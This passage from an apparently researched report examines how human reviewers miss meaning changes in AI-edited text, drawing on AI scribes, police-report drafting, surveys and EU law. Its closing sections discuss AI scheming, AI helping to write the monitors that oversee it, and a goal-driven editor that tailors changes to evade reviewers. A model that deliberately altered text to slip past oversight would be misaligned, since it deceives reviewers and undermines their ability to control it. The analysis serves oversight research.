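Having a second person check the edit is the most familiar safeguard, and in theory it helps a lot. If two reviewers each catch 60% of meaning changes and their misses are independent, both miss a given change 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so together they catch 84%. The chance of catching all four changes in the invented document rises from about 13% with one reviewer to about 50% with two (0.84⁴).

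Two reviewers also raise more false alarms than one. If each wrongly flags 10% of harmless edits, at least one of them will flag 19%, which is about 7 of the 36 harmless edits instead of 3.6. The pair still distinguishes meaning changes from harmless edits better than one reviewer does, with a combined d′ of about 1.9 compared with 1.5, so the improvement isn't just the result of a lower threshold for flagging edits. But it depends on acting on every change that either reviewer reports. If they fix only the changes both report, their hit rate falls to 36%.

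The assumption of independence is the weak point. A change that one person misses is often a hard one, so the next person is likely to miss it too. If h is the hit rate for a particular change, and both reviewers find the same changes hard, then

share that both miss = (1 − average h)² + variance of h

The second reviewer adds less when the changes differ more in difficulty. The table shows this for the four changes with unequal hit rates from the earlier example.

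| Hit rates for the four changes | One reviewer: average caught | One reviewer: chance of catching all four | Two reviewers: average caught | Two reviewers: chance of catching all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% for each | 60% | 13% | 84% | 50% |
| 90%, 90%, 50% and 10% | 60% | 4% | 73% | 14% |

The reviewers in the second pair are individually as good, on average, as those in the first. But both usually miss the hardest change, and even together they have only a 19% chance of catching it.

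In Cymek's first experiment, the two inspectors in a pair missed the same targets only about as often as would be expected if their misses were independent. People working alone found 40% of the targets, while pairs whose members could not see each other's results found 71%. Two independent inspectors who each found 40% would together have found about 64%, but the people in pairs did somewhat better individually than those working alone. At their individual hit rates, two independent inspectors would have found about 73%. The pairs spent nearly twice as long on each image and raised about twice as many false alarms as people working alone.

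Those targets were all the same letter, so they probably varied much less in difficulty than meaning changes do. Two people reviewing an edited text may also share blind spots. Both may read a contradiction charitably or pay little attention to a claim in a subordinate clause. Reviewers who don't have the original can't notice a deletion that leaves a good sentence behind, however many of them there are.

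People may also try less hard when they know that somebody else is checking, which psychologists call social loafing. Cymek did not find this effect in pairs who worked without seeing each other's results. But in earlier research that Cymek reviews, people who monitored an automated chemical plant in pairs checked it less than people who monitored it alone. In one of those studies, the two members of a pair combined checked no more of the system's decisions than one person working alone.

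Two reviewers should miss fewer of the same changes if they work from different information. The author could read the edit for anything they did not mean, while a colleague compares it with the original line by line. The colleague could then catch a deleted "perhaps" that the author overlooked because they remembered writing it. The author could catch a claim that seems faithful to the draft but isn't what they meant.

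## Observations and surveys from everyday use

Researchers studying everyday use have to rely on existing records, such as drafts saved by software, complaints and company documents, and on people's own accounts of how carefully they check, because nobody in ordinary work plants errors in a text or lists what its author meant. These sources cover far more people than most of the experiments do, and those people are dealing with real patients and police reports. But most of the records contain only what reviewers changed, so they are much better evidence of what people notice than of what they miss.

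### Visit notes

Some of the best records of everyday use come from medicine. Many clinicians now use an AI scribe, a program that listens to a consultation and drafts a note for the clinician to correct and sign.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. The vendor could supply editing data for only 960 individual notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians.

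A physician may leave a note unedited because the draft was good or because they never read it. Suppose physicians sign a share s of notes without reading them, and a share g of the notes they do read need no changes. Then

share unedited = s + (1 − s) × g

Reviewers left 14.9% of drafts unedited. They may have read every draft and found these acceptable as written, or they may have signed these unread and changed every draft they did read. The figure fits both explanations equally well.

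The physicians also rated 356 drafts for errors and found none in 68% of them. Far more drafts seem to have been error-free than went unedited, so the unedited notes could all have been error-free. Physicians evidently also edit many notes for reasons other than correcting errors.

Taylor and colleagues suggest monitoring the share of notes that physicians sign unedited, because a rise could mean that vigilance is declining. The share would also rise if the AI scribe improved, so a hospital would need to check the quality of a sample of drafts at the same time. Timing would also help to separate the two explanations. *For the record* describes simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note, so a physician who signs a long note within ten seconds has probably not read it.

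As in the experiment with planted errors, an edit does not prove that the clinician read the note carefully. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) analysed 30,000 consultations from Abridge, a company that sells an AI scribe. They estimate that in over 45% of the edited notes, the clinician had added information that the model's inputs did not support. Much of this information may be accurate, such as a test result that nobody mentioned aloud, but a clinician can add a test result without reading the paragraph above it.

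Clinicians vary widely in how much they edit AI-drafted notes. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared the medical and everyday terms in 71,173 sections of draft notes with those in the final versions at the University of California, Irvine. Of 207 clinicians with enough sections to classify, 28 made such large changes that they were probably restructuring the drafts, while four made almost no changes in any section. Those four may not have been reading the drafts, or they may have used the AI scribe only where it worked well. According to *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians often use the scribe only for the parts of a note where they consider it more reliable.

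Few edits concern certainty or tone. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) classified 713 edited passages from 200 notes. They found changes to tests and procedures in 40% of the passages and changes to symptoms in 30%. Only 4.1% involved certainty, such as changing "due to" to "likely due to", and 3.1% involved empathy or politeness. Zhou and colleagues found no hedging-related replacement in about 90% of note sections.

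These clinicians may have been satisfied with the drafts' level of certainty, or may not have checked it. Guo and colleagues also included only notes that clinicians had edited, so their percentages don't apply to AI notes in general.

### Errors in drafts and signed notes

In the Davis pilot, physicians found omissions in 18% of the drafts they rated, made-up information in 11.5%, and real information that was wrongly included or attributed in 9.3%. They judged that 5.3% of the drafts contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it.

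Some of the errors were subtle meaning changes. One draft told a patient to take a medicine "for one month" when the physician had said to continue it only under certain conditions. Another recorded a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* describes how a scribe can turn a clinician's question into something the patient reported, or a relative's illness into the patient's own, and the resulting sentence may still read well.

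The physicians in the pilot rated notes from their own consultations. Knowing what had happened should have helped them, but they would probably overlook the same errors when rating a note as when signing it. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* has the same weakness, because its safety data come from clinicians auditing their own notes. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) relies on physicians' feedback, which includes reports of incorrect vaccination records and invented diagnoses. Feedback can reveal unexpected types of error, but not how common they are.

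The independent audit *One note in three* (2026) avoids this problem but creates another. It covers 565 notes that three commercial scribes drafted from the same 142 consultations, some of them scripted. The auditors collected 13,678 possible errors, discarded the less important ones, and had two AI models try to refute the other 5,898, which left 618. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the notes in the sample contained a verified failure. One kind of failure was recording a treatment as given although the clinician had explicitly retracted it.

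To measure how many errors its clinicians catch, a hospital first has to decide what counts as an error. Comparing one team's error rate for drafts with another team's error rate for signed notes is also risky, because the difference could come entirely from the standards they used.

The audit covered drafts, and there seems to be no comparable count of meaning changes that remain in signed AI notes from everyday practice. *For the record* reports a reduction in errors, but it studied older speech-recognition notes. A small comparison in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* gives some idea of what reviewers catch. Six physicians worked from the same 50 AI drafts, one of which described a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five physicians removed the invented treatment, and the least experienced left it in.

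That is a good result, but it concerns only one error, and an invented splint is a concrete fact rather than a subtle change in meaning. The drafts also contained six omissions. When the physicians wrote the same notes without AI, they left out the corresponding item in 21 of 36 cases, so some of the omissions an auditor counts may be details that physicians don't think worth recording.

Errors that remain in a signed note can spread. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, point out that referrals, billing codes and other AI tools draw on signed notes, and that clinicians copy them into later notes. If a draft leaves out a patient's breathlessness, the next clinician may not know that anyone discussed it. Sorin and Klang want researchers to follow errors from the consultation through the signed note and into later care.

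Patients sometimes find the errors themselves. MDLinx's *‘Please, please proofread your AI notes’* describes a Reddit post by a physician assistant who was on medical leave with a serious illness. The notes from their own appointments gave the wrong dates for when symptoms began and recorded new problems as chronic, pre-existing conditions. The post is anonymous and doesn't include the clinicians' account, but few patients without medical training would notice errors like these.

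### Replies to patients

AI systems also draft replies to patients' messages, and clinicians ignore many of the drafts. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* reports that 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital sent 919 messages over 16 weeks. They started from the AI draft in 58% of cases and kept more than a tenth of its text in 43% of those, or about a quarter of all messages. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that clinicians used the drafts about 20% of the time in a study of more than 55,000 patient messages.

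In the simulation, which tested drafts with serious planted errors, 35–45% of doctors sent each faulty reply unedited. The live figures look much better, but they include every draft, good or bad. A clinician may ignore a draft because it is wrong, because it is too long or because typing a short reply is quicker. The NYU researchers, whom TechTarget quotes, could not tell for certain whether clinicians had read the drafts they didn't use. They estimated that reading a draft adds 135% to the time it takes to read the patient's message alone, which gives clinicians a good reason to skip it.

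Clinicians who use an AI draft may keep its tone even when they correct its content. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* includes a study by Tai-Seale and colleagues of 10,679 replies. Examples from the study showed physicians keeping the AI's pleasantries while making substantive changes. Some physicians found the drafts' tone too nice, but others valued the added empathy, so those who kept the pleasantries may have liked them.

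### Police reports

Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras, sells a program called Draft One that writes police reports from body-camera audio, but not video. The officer is supposed to correct the draft, add details where the program has left bracketed gaps, and sign a statement that they have reviewed the report and made it consistent with their memory. The civil liberties group ACLU (2024) describes the bracketed gaps as one of the product's two purported safeguards. Police departments can also turn on an option that inserts obvious errors for the officer to remove.

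Both measures make it harder to submit a report without looking at it. Neither tests whether an officer would notice a subtle change, since a bracketed gap and an absurd sentence both stand out. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, also found that officers can quickly delete the gaps instead of filling them in. Axon had told one department about a bug that, on at least three occasions, let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting unread reports.

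The program works only from speech, which could cause subtler problems. EFF gives the example of a suspect who says "yeah" throughout a conversation to show they are listening. A draft could present this as agreement, or even a confession. The officer was there and may remember what the suspect meant, but a prosecutor who reads the report later has no reason to question it.

It is difficult to check how well officers review these drafts because the program does not keep them. An Axon product manager said at a public discussion that "we don't store the original draft and that's by design", explaining that the company did not want to create "disclosure headaches" for its customers. The audit logs that EFF examined record that an officer requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what the officer changed. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office could identify more than 3,000 reports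 written with Draft One only because the office requires a disclosure at the end of each.

Axon can compare AI drafts with officers' final reports when a police department agrees to it. Axon's *Edit Analysis for Draft One* (2025) explains that a language model summarises the officer's changes and removes personal information, and that no Axon employee looks at the data. These summaries could show which mistakes officers correct most often, but identifying the mistakes they leave in would require comparing the final report with the recording.

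California's SB 524, which became law in October 2025, now requires police to disclose that they used AI to write a report and to keep the first draft for as long as the final report. With both versions and the body-camera video, a defence lawyer or researcher could check whether an error came from the program and whether the officer caught it.

Most of the evidence so far that officers correct drafts is indirect. Techdirt describes a study in which the criminologist Ian Adams compared the times at which officers in the Manchester, New Hampshire, police department started and filed their reports. Officers who used Draft One were no faster, because they spent so long removing irrelevant details, fixing inaccuracies and adding facts the program had missed. They were clearly reading the drafts, but the time stamps can't show how many errors remained.

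In Heber City, Utah, an AI-drafted police report stated that an officer had turned into a frog. The software had picked up dialogue from *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing in the background. A sergeant said the incident taught the department how important it is to correct the reports. Dialogue from a crime drama might have seemed much more believable.

### Wikipedia and published corrections

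In March 2026, editors of the English-language Wikipedia banned the use of language models to generate or rewrite articles. Information Age reports that they approved the rule by 40 votes to 2. The only exceptions are translation and copyediting. Editors may ask a model to suggest "basic copyedits to their own writing" and use some of them after human review, as long as the model adds no content of its own.

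Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes the rule's warning that editors should be careful because models "can go beyond what you ask of them" and change the meaning of a text so that the cited sources no longer support it. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, quotes a version of the exception that permitted "refinements" instead of basic copyedits. Limiting the exception to basic copyedits should reduce the number of changes a reviewer has to check.

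The warning shows that experienced editors take the problem seriously, but nobody seems to have counted how many articles such edits have altered. Wikipedia keeps every saved version of an article, but an editor who polishes a paragraph with AI before posting it saves only the polished version. Anyone who studies the paragraph later has no original to compare it with, which is also a problem for researchers who study AI-written peer reviews. Researchers and readers can still check whether the cited source supports the sentence, a check that most letters and reports don't offer their readers.

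There seems to be no published correction or retraction in which the publisher or author confirms that an AI edit changed a claim and that a person then approved the edit. This may still happen, because corrections usually give the error and the correct version, not the program that introduced the error. To report that an AI edit was the cause, the author would need to have kept the original draft and be willing to admit to not reading the edited one closely enough.

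### What people say about checking

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), produced for the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, is the largest available survey in which people were asked directly about checking AI output. It covered over 48,000 people in 47 countries, including more than 32,000 workers, with interviews beginning in November 2024. The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper, reports among its key findings that 66% rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy and 56% make mistakes in their work because of AI. The Australian figures, published separately (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025), were 57% and 59% respectively.

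The first figure is the share of people who failed to check AI output, not the share of output that went unchecked. Someone who neglected to check once may count the same as someone who never checks. Suppose a worker uses 20 pieces of AI output and has a 5% chance of failing to check each one. The chance of skipping at least one check is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A workforce that checks 95% of its AI output could therefore produce a result close to the survey's two-thirds.

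The survey also didn't ask specifically about edits to people's own writing. Someone who has a model polish a letter may feel there is nothing to evaluate, because they supplied the facts. Evaluating accuracy could also mean looking up a statistic without rereading the sentence around it.

People's accounts of how they work with AI aren't always reliable. Most of the officers in Manchester believed that Draft One made them faster, although the time stamps showed otherwise. People may be just as mistaken about how carefully they review. Those who admit they don't check are probably telling the truth, since few people would make that up, but many who say they check may only skim.

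How often people edit AI text also depends heavily on the setting. In the experiments by Röttger and colleagues, writers left 77% of the AI paragraphs about their opinions unedited, while the Davis physicians left only 14.9% of their notes unedited. This may be because the physicians were legally and professionally responsible for their notes, whereas the writers were paid to complete a survey. But notes are also much longer than paragraphs, so they contain more to change, and the physicians may have been adding information rather than correcting meaning.

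### Changes that leave no record

If nobody notices a meaning change, there is no edit, complaint or correction to count. Even in a perfect record of corrections, the number would depend on two things:

corrections = number of meaning changes × hit rate

Clinicians who catch 20% of 100 meaning changes make 20 corrections, the same number as clinicians who catch 80% of 25. If clinicians at a hospital start reading more carefully, the extra corrections could therefore make its AI scribe seem to be getting worse.

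Changes that people don't notice go unrecorded, and they probably differ from the recorded ones. A patient can recognise the wrong date for a first symptom, and an officer can recognise an error in a report that says someone turned into a frog, but a deleted "possibly" leaves no such clue. Records of everyday use therefore probably understate changes in certainty and tone even more than they understate factual errors.

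One way to estimate what is missing is to have two people check the same texts separately. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the size of animal populations. If the reviewers' finds are independent and all the changes are equally easy to spot, then

estimated total = (changes the first finds × changes the second finds) / changes both find

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 meaning changes, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 20. Together they have found 16, so about 4 are still in the text.

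When some changes are harder to spot than others, the estimate is too low. In the earlier example of a document with four meaning changes and hit rates of 90%, 90%, 50% and 10%, each reviewer would find an average of 2.4 changes, and an average of 1.88 would be found by both. Over many documents like this, the method would estimate about 3.1 changes per document instead of four, mostly because the reviewers rarely find the hardest one. A hospital that has recordings of its consultations could avoid this by comparing a random sample of signed notes with the recordings.

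## Human review as a safeguard in law and in AI oversight

Rules that rely on human review rarely require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers miss. A hospital could estimate this for its clinicians by comparing signed notes with recordings. The European Union's AI Act relies on reviewers in two ways. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee AI systems in sensitive uses, and Article 50(4) lets publishers leave AI-written text unlabelled if a person has reviewed it.

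### Article 14 and automation bias

Article 14 applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in education, asylum cases or criminal proceedings. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. Article 14 would usually not cover a general tool for polishing letters.

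The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the provider of a high-risk system (roughly, its developer) to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias.

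Awareness is probably the least useful thing the article could have required. Röttger and colleagues warned some writers about AI's exaggerations, but those writers edited no more than the others, and Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that instructions do not prevent automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier add that the duty to enable awareness should not fall on the provider, or at least not on the provider alone, because the bias occurs in the organisation that uses the system. That organisation decides who does the checking and in what conditions. The duty is also hard to enforce, because proving that a reviewer deferred too much to a machine usually requires knowing what the right answer was.

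Other parts of Article 14 are more promising. It calls for "appropriate human-machine interface tools", which for an editing system could include showing the original next to the edit. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Requiring both reviewers to agree is the better way to combine them, since either can block a mistake.

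The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July delayed them (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products (Council of the EU, *Artificial Intelligence*).

### Article 50(4) and the exemption for reviewed text

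Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) has required organisations and professionals to disclose when they use AI to generate or manipulate text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. The maximum fine for breaking the rule is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

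The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026) set a fairly demanding standard for review. Someone with relevant knowledge must deliberately examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check its facts. Spell-checking, cursory approval and review by another AI system do not count.

A reviewer could meet this standard and still miss a meaning change, because the guidelines do not require reviewers to compare the text with the writer's original. Fact-checkers compare a text with its sources. If a study found that a new rota "may have reduced" absences, a good fact-checker should catch an edit that changes this to "reduced". But if an edit makes a columnist's mild support for a tax sound enthusiastic, the text may contain no factual error. The reviewer would need to see the original draft or ask the columnist.

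The guidelines also say that a publisher loses the exemption if AI makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off. This closes a loophole, but only if somebody notices that the changes were substantive. An editor who runs a final grammar check that removes a "perhaps" may honestly believe that the exemption still holds.

Article 50(2) separately requires providers of editing tools to put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated or manipulated content. It exempts standard editing and changes that do not substantially alter the input or its meaning, such as grammar correction and minor polishing, but not rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

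By these definitions, Claude Haiku's revision of the self-driving-car essay would probably need a mark, even though the request was to correct grammar. To apply the exemption correctly, a tool would have to detect when it had changed the meaning, which language models do unreliably, especially when the change is an omission. A provider could avoid this problem by marking everything. Either way, the mark shows that AI generated or altered the text, but not which sentence to check.

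### Green's objection and the case for review

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, final version 2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that people mostly can't do the checking required of them, and that the requirement can therefore do harm. An agency can adopt a flawed system, point to the person who checks it, and treat the problem as solved. If the system then hurts someone, the blame may fall on the reviewer instead of the agency or the vendor.

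Green would make institutions responsible for oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, and the public would have a chance to review the justification and evidence. Policymakers still tend to prefer the simpler option of requiring human review. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as quickly becoming the default safeguard in American proposals for AI in government.

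Article 50(4) is open to Green's objection. The exemption lets human review replace the label that would have told readers AI was involved, but nobody has to measure how often that review catches errors. If the reviewer misses a meaning change, readers get the altered text without a label.

But there is a good case for keeping reviewers, because they catch gross errors, such as the claims that an officer had turned into a frog and that a splint had been applied when none had. Even Green cites a case in which staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Dropping human review because people miss deleted hedges would let gross errors through too.

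Review also makes someone accountable. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists several purposes a person can serve besides correcting errors, including accountability and respect for the people affected. A patient may reasonably want a doctor to take responsibility for a letter, even if the doctor will miss some mistakes in it. However, reviewers could be blamed for things they could not have seen. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that failures of oversight are often out of the reviewer's control and warns against making reviewers legal scapegoats. Article 50(4) partly avoids this problem because a publishing company can hold editorial responsibility instead of the individual who read the text.

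Expecting review can also change how companies build their systems, since a provider that must make oversight possible has to consider what the overseer will see. This may take a law. Axon designed Draft One, its software for drafting police reports, not to keep the AI's first draft, and California now requires the police to keep it.

Crootof and colleagues conclude that policymakers should regulate the person and machine as a single system, instead of just requiring that a person be involved. This answers Green better than pointing to errors that reviewers have caught. For edited text, the rules would require that the reviewer get the original and enough time to compare the two versions, and that someone occasionally test how many changes in meaning the reviewer misses.

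### Whether small shifts escape regulation

Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models shift the stance of users' posts, and they argue that EU law leaves a "severe accountability gap". The University of Oxford, their university, titled its announcement *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation*. That claim is broader than the paper's argument that the law does not prevent such shifts.

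The legal texts support much of that argument. Article 50(4) does not cover people who post in a purely personal capacity, or platforms that only pass on what others have written. The Act's high-risk list includes systems intended to influence elections or voting, but a company whose editor slants posts by accident has no such intention. Tsirtsis and colleagues also doubt that the slant would count as one of the "systemic risks" that makers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce. However, they wrongly describe the Act as not yet in force. It entered into force in August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages.

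The broader claim is too strong, because at least two rules apply to these edits. A platform that supplies its own editing tool can count as the provider of an AI system, and Article 50(2) would require it to mark any rewrite that substantially changes a post's meaning. The paper mentions this duty only in a footnote. The duty is a weak remedy, though, because the exemption for insubstantial changes is most likely to cover the small shifts that worry the Oxford team. For example, a rewrite that changed a post from opposing gun control to supporting it would need a mark, but one that made mild support slightly warmer might not.

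The other rule is in the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, including harm to civic discourse and elections. Tsirtsis and colleagues think biased edits probably don't count as such a risk because they are not false or misleading. But the European Commission describes the risk as negative effects on civic discourse "including through disinformation", which suggests that disinformation is not the only possible cause. The larger obstacle to applying the rule is that nobody has yet shown that biased edits harm civic discourse on a real platform, as Tsirtsis and colleagues accept.

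So no rule clearly forbids a small, consistent slant or requires a company to test for one. A label would also do little for the writer, because readers would learn that AI had altered the post but not what the writer had meant.

### Reviewers in AI development

The companies that build AI systems also depend on human reviewers, who rate responses for use in training and may approve documents that AI has drafted or edited, such as safety policies and reports on model test results. Changing a single word in these documents can have serious consequences. If a policy says the company "will" delay a release when a model fails a test, changing "will" to "may" makes the delay optional.

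*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticises Google DeepMind's reliance on oversight in its safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The company argued that its models were not capable of scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that their developers do not share. The reviewers object that the company assumes, without demonstrating it, that it oversees AI systems at least as well as it oversees human employees. They expect AI output to outgrow the capacity to review it, and growing trust to reduce scrutiny. These are predictions, but they fit the research on automation complacency.

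The reviewers also describe a circular problem. If AI systems help to write the monitors and evaluations that later oversee AI, the oversight is no longer independent. An unnoticed change in an evaluation report could weaken the next check as well as the current one.

Wu's reward models tolerated a modest share of randomly flipped labels, but real errors in rating model responses may not be random. Hosking and colleagues found that workers reported too few errors in assertive text and gave it higher scores. A reward model trained on such ratings could learn to reward assertiveness, and collecting more of them would not correct this.

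### How shifts accumulate

Suppose each edit changes how certain a document sounds by an average of b points on some scale, with random variation around that average. If s is the standard deviation of the variation and the edits are independent, then after n edits

average total shift = n × b

typical random variation in the total = s × √n

The shift in one direction grows in proportion to the number of edits, while the random part grows only with the square root of that number. If each edit makes the document sound 1 point more certain on average (b = 1), with a standard deviation of 2 points (s = 2), about 31% of edits would make it sound less certain. A reviewer who looked at a few of them might therefore see no pattern. After 25 edits, the document would sound 25 points more certain on average, with a standard deviation of 10.

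If b were zero, the average total would be zero too, but the standard deviation would still be 10. Random errors therefore cancel only partly in a single document, but they cancel much better across many. If 1,000 documents each get one edit, the random part of their average shift shrinks to about 0.06 points, while a consistent shift of one point remains. This cancellation is little help to someone who has signed one bad contract, because the offsetting errors are in other people's contracts.

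The calculation probably exaggerates the effect of repeated edits by a language model, since the model may change less once the text sounds like its own writing. The simplest version of Tsirtsis and colleagues' model instead assumes that each edit moves the text a fixed fraction of the remaining distance towards the language model's preferred position. If the fraction is 10%, ten edits cover about 65% of the original distance. Later edits add less and less, but the text still ends up close to that position.

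Reviewers can also turn random errors into a consistent slant. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, about 10% of people noticed a slant they agreed with and 30% noticed one they disagreed with. If a reviewer caught changes in meaning at those rates, and an AI system made 100 changes in each direction, the reviewer would miss 90 of the changes they agreed with and 70 of those they disagreed with. The final text would lean towards the reviewer's view, although the AI's errors were balanced. Reviewers with opposing views would partly cancel each other out, but staff who write an organisation's policies may well hold mostly the same opinions.

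### An estimate for 1,000 documents

Suppose an organisation's staff approve 1,000 AI-edited documents that they did not write themselves. The doctors who checked AI-drafted replies are the closest match among the experiments, and they missed about 67% of the planted errors. If each affected document contains one meaning change, then

unnoticed changes = 1,000 × share of documents with a change × miss rate

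The last column of the table uses a lower miss rate of 26%, from the witnesses who reread their own altered statements within half an hour. This rate is a better guide for authors who check edits to their own work.

| Share of documents with a meaning change | Documents affected | Unnoticed at a 67% miss rate | Unnoticed at a 26% miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 5% | 50 | 34 | 13 |
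| 20% | 200 | 134 | 52 |
| 50% | 500 | 335 | 130 |

Switching between the two miss rates changes the result by a factor of about 2.6, while moving from the top row to the bottom changes it by a factor of 50. The result therefore depends more on how often edits change meaning, which researchers know less about, than on how good the reviewers are.

The best available clue comes from Wu, Ho and colleagues, who had four researchers judge AI rewrites of scientific claims. The researchers thought that 18% of the rewrites had changed the meaning, though they often disagreed about which ones. Each rewrite covered a single claim, but a document contains many. If an edit has only a 2% chance of altering each claim, a document with 20 claims has about a 33% chance of containing at least one that was altered. Documents that were only checked for grammar probably belong much nearer the top of the table.

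The miss rate also probably varies between rows. Four of the doctors' 18 drafts contained errors, so their 67% miss rate fits the 20% row best. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so the true figure in the top row may be higher than seven, though it can't exceed ten because only ten documents are affected.

It also matters whether the unnoticed changes make claims stronger or weaker. In the 20% row, 134 of the 1,000 documents keep a meaning change that nobody noticed. If the changes were equally likely to go either way, the number of documents that overstate a claim would usually differ from the number that understate one by fewer than 25. If 80% of the changes made a claim stronger, about 107 documents would overstate a claim and 27 would understate one. Anyone who later summarised the whole set would then get a distorted picture, even though the other 866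 documents contained no unnoticed change.

### Accidental drift and deliberate alteration

Most of the evidence on AI edits concerns accidental drift, in which a model asked only to improve a text also changes its meaning. A person, or possibly a model with a goal of its own, can also change the meaning deliberately.

Some cases fall between the two. Tsirtsis and colleagues rebuilt a feature of the social network X in which the AI model Grok adds context to a post. They tried it on 39 posts that supported abortion rights and 39 that opposed them. Grok's statements backed the pro-choice posts 35% of the time and contradicted them 10% of the time. They backed the pro-life posts more than half the time and contradicted them 4% of the time. The researchers removed X's instructions one by one and traced most of the imbalance to an instruction to challenge mainstream narratives. X wrote that instruction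 on purpose, but the experiment can't show whether anyone at X intended its effect on abortion. That intent could matter legally, because the AI Act's high-risk category for election influence depends on what a system is intended to do.

In the experiments with human reviewers, researchers deliberately planted errors in the doctors' drafts and altered the witnesses' statements. But they chose those changes in advance and did not adapt them to what each reviewer tended to miss. An editor that did so could push the miss rate well above 67%, and all its changes could shift the meaning in the same direction. The dispute over DeepMind's safety case is about this kind of deliberate behaviour, so a reviewer's good record of catching accidental changes in meaning would be weak evidence for either side.
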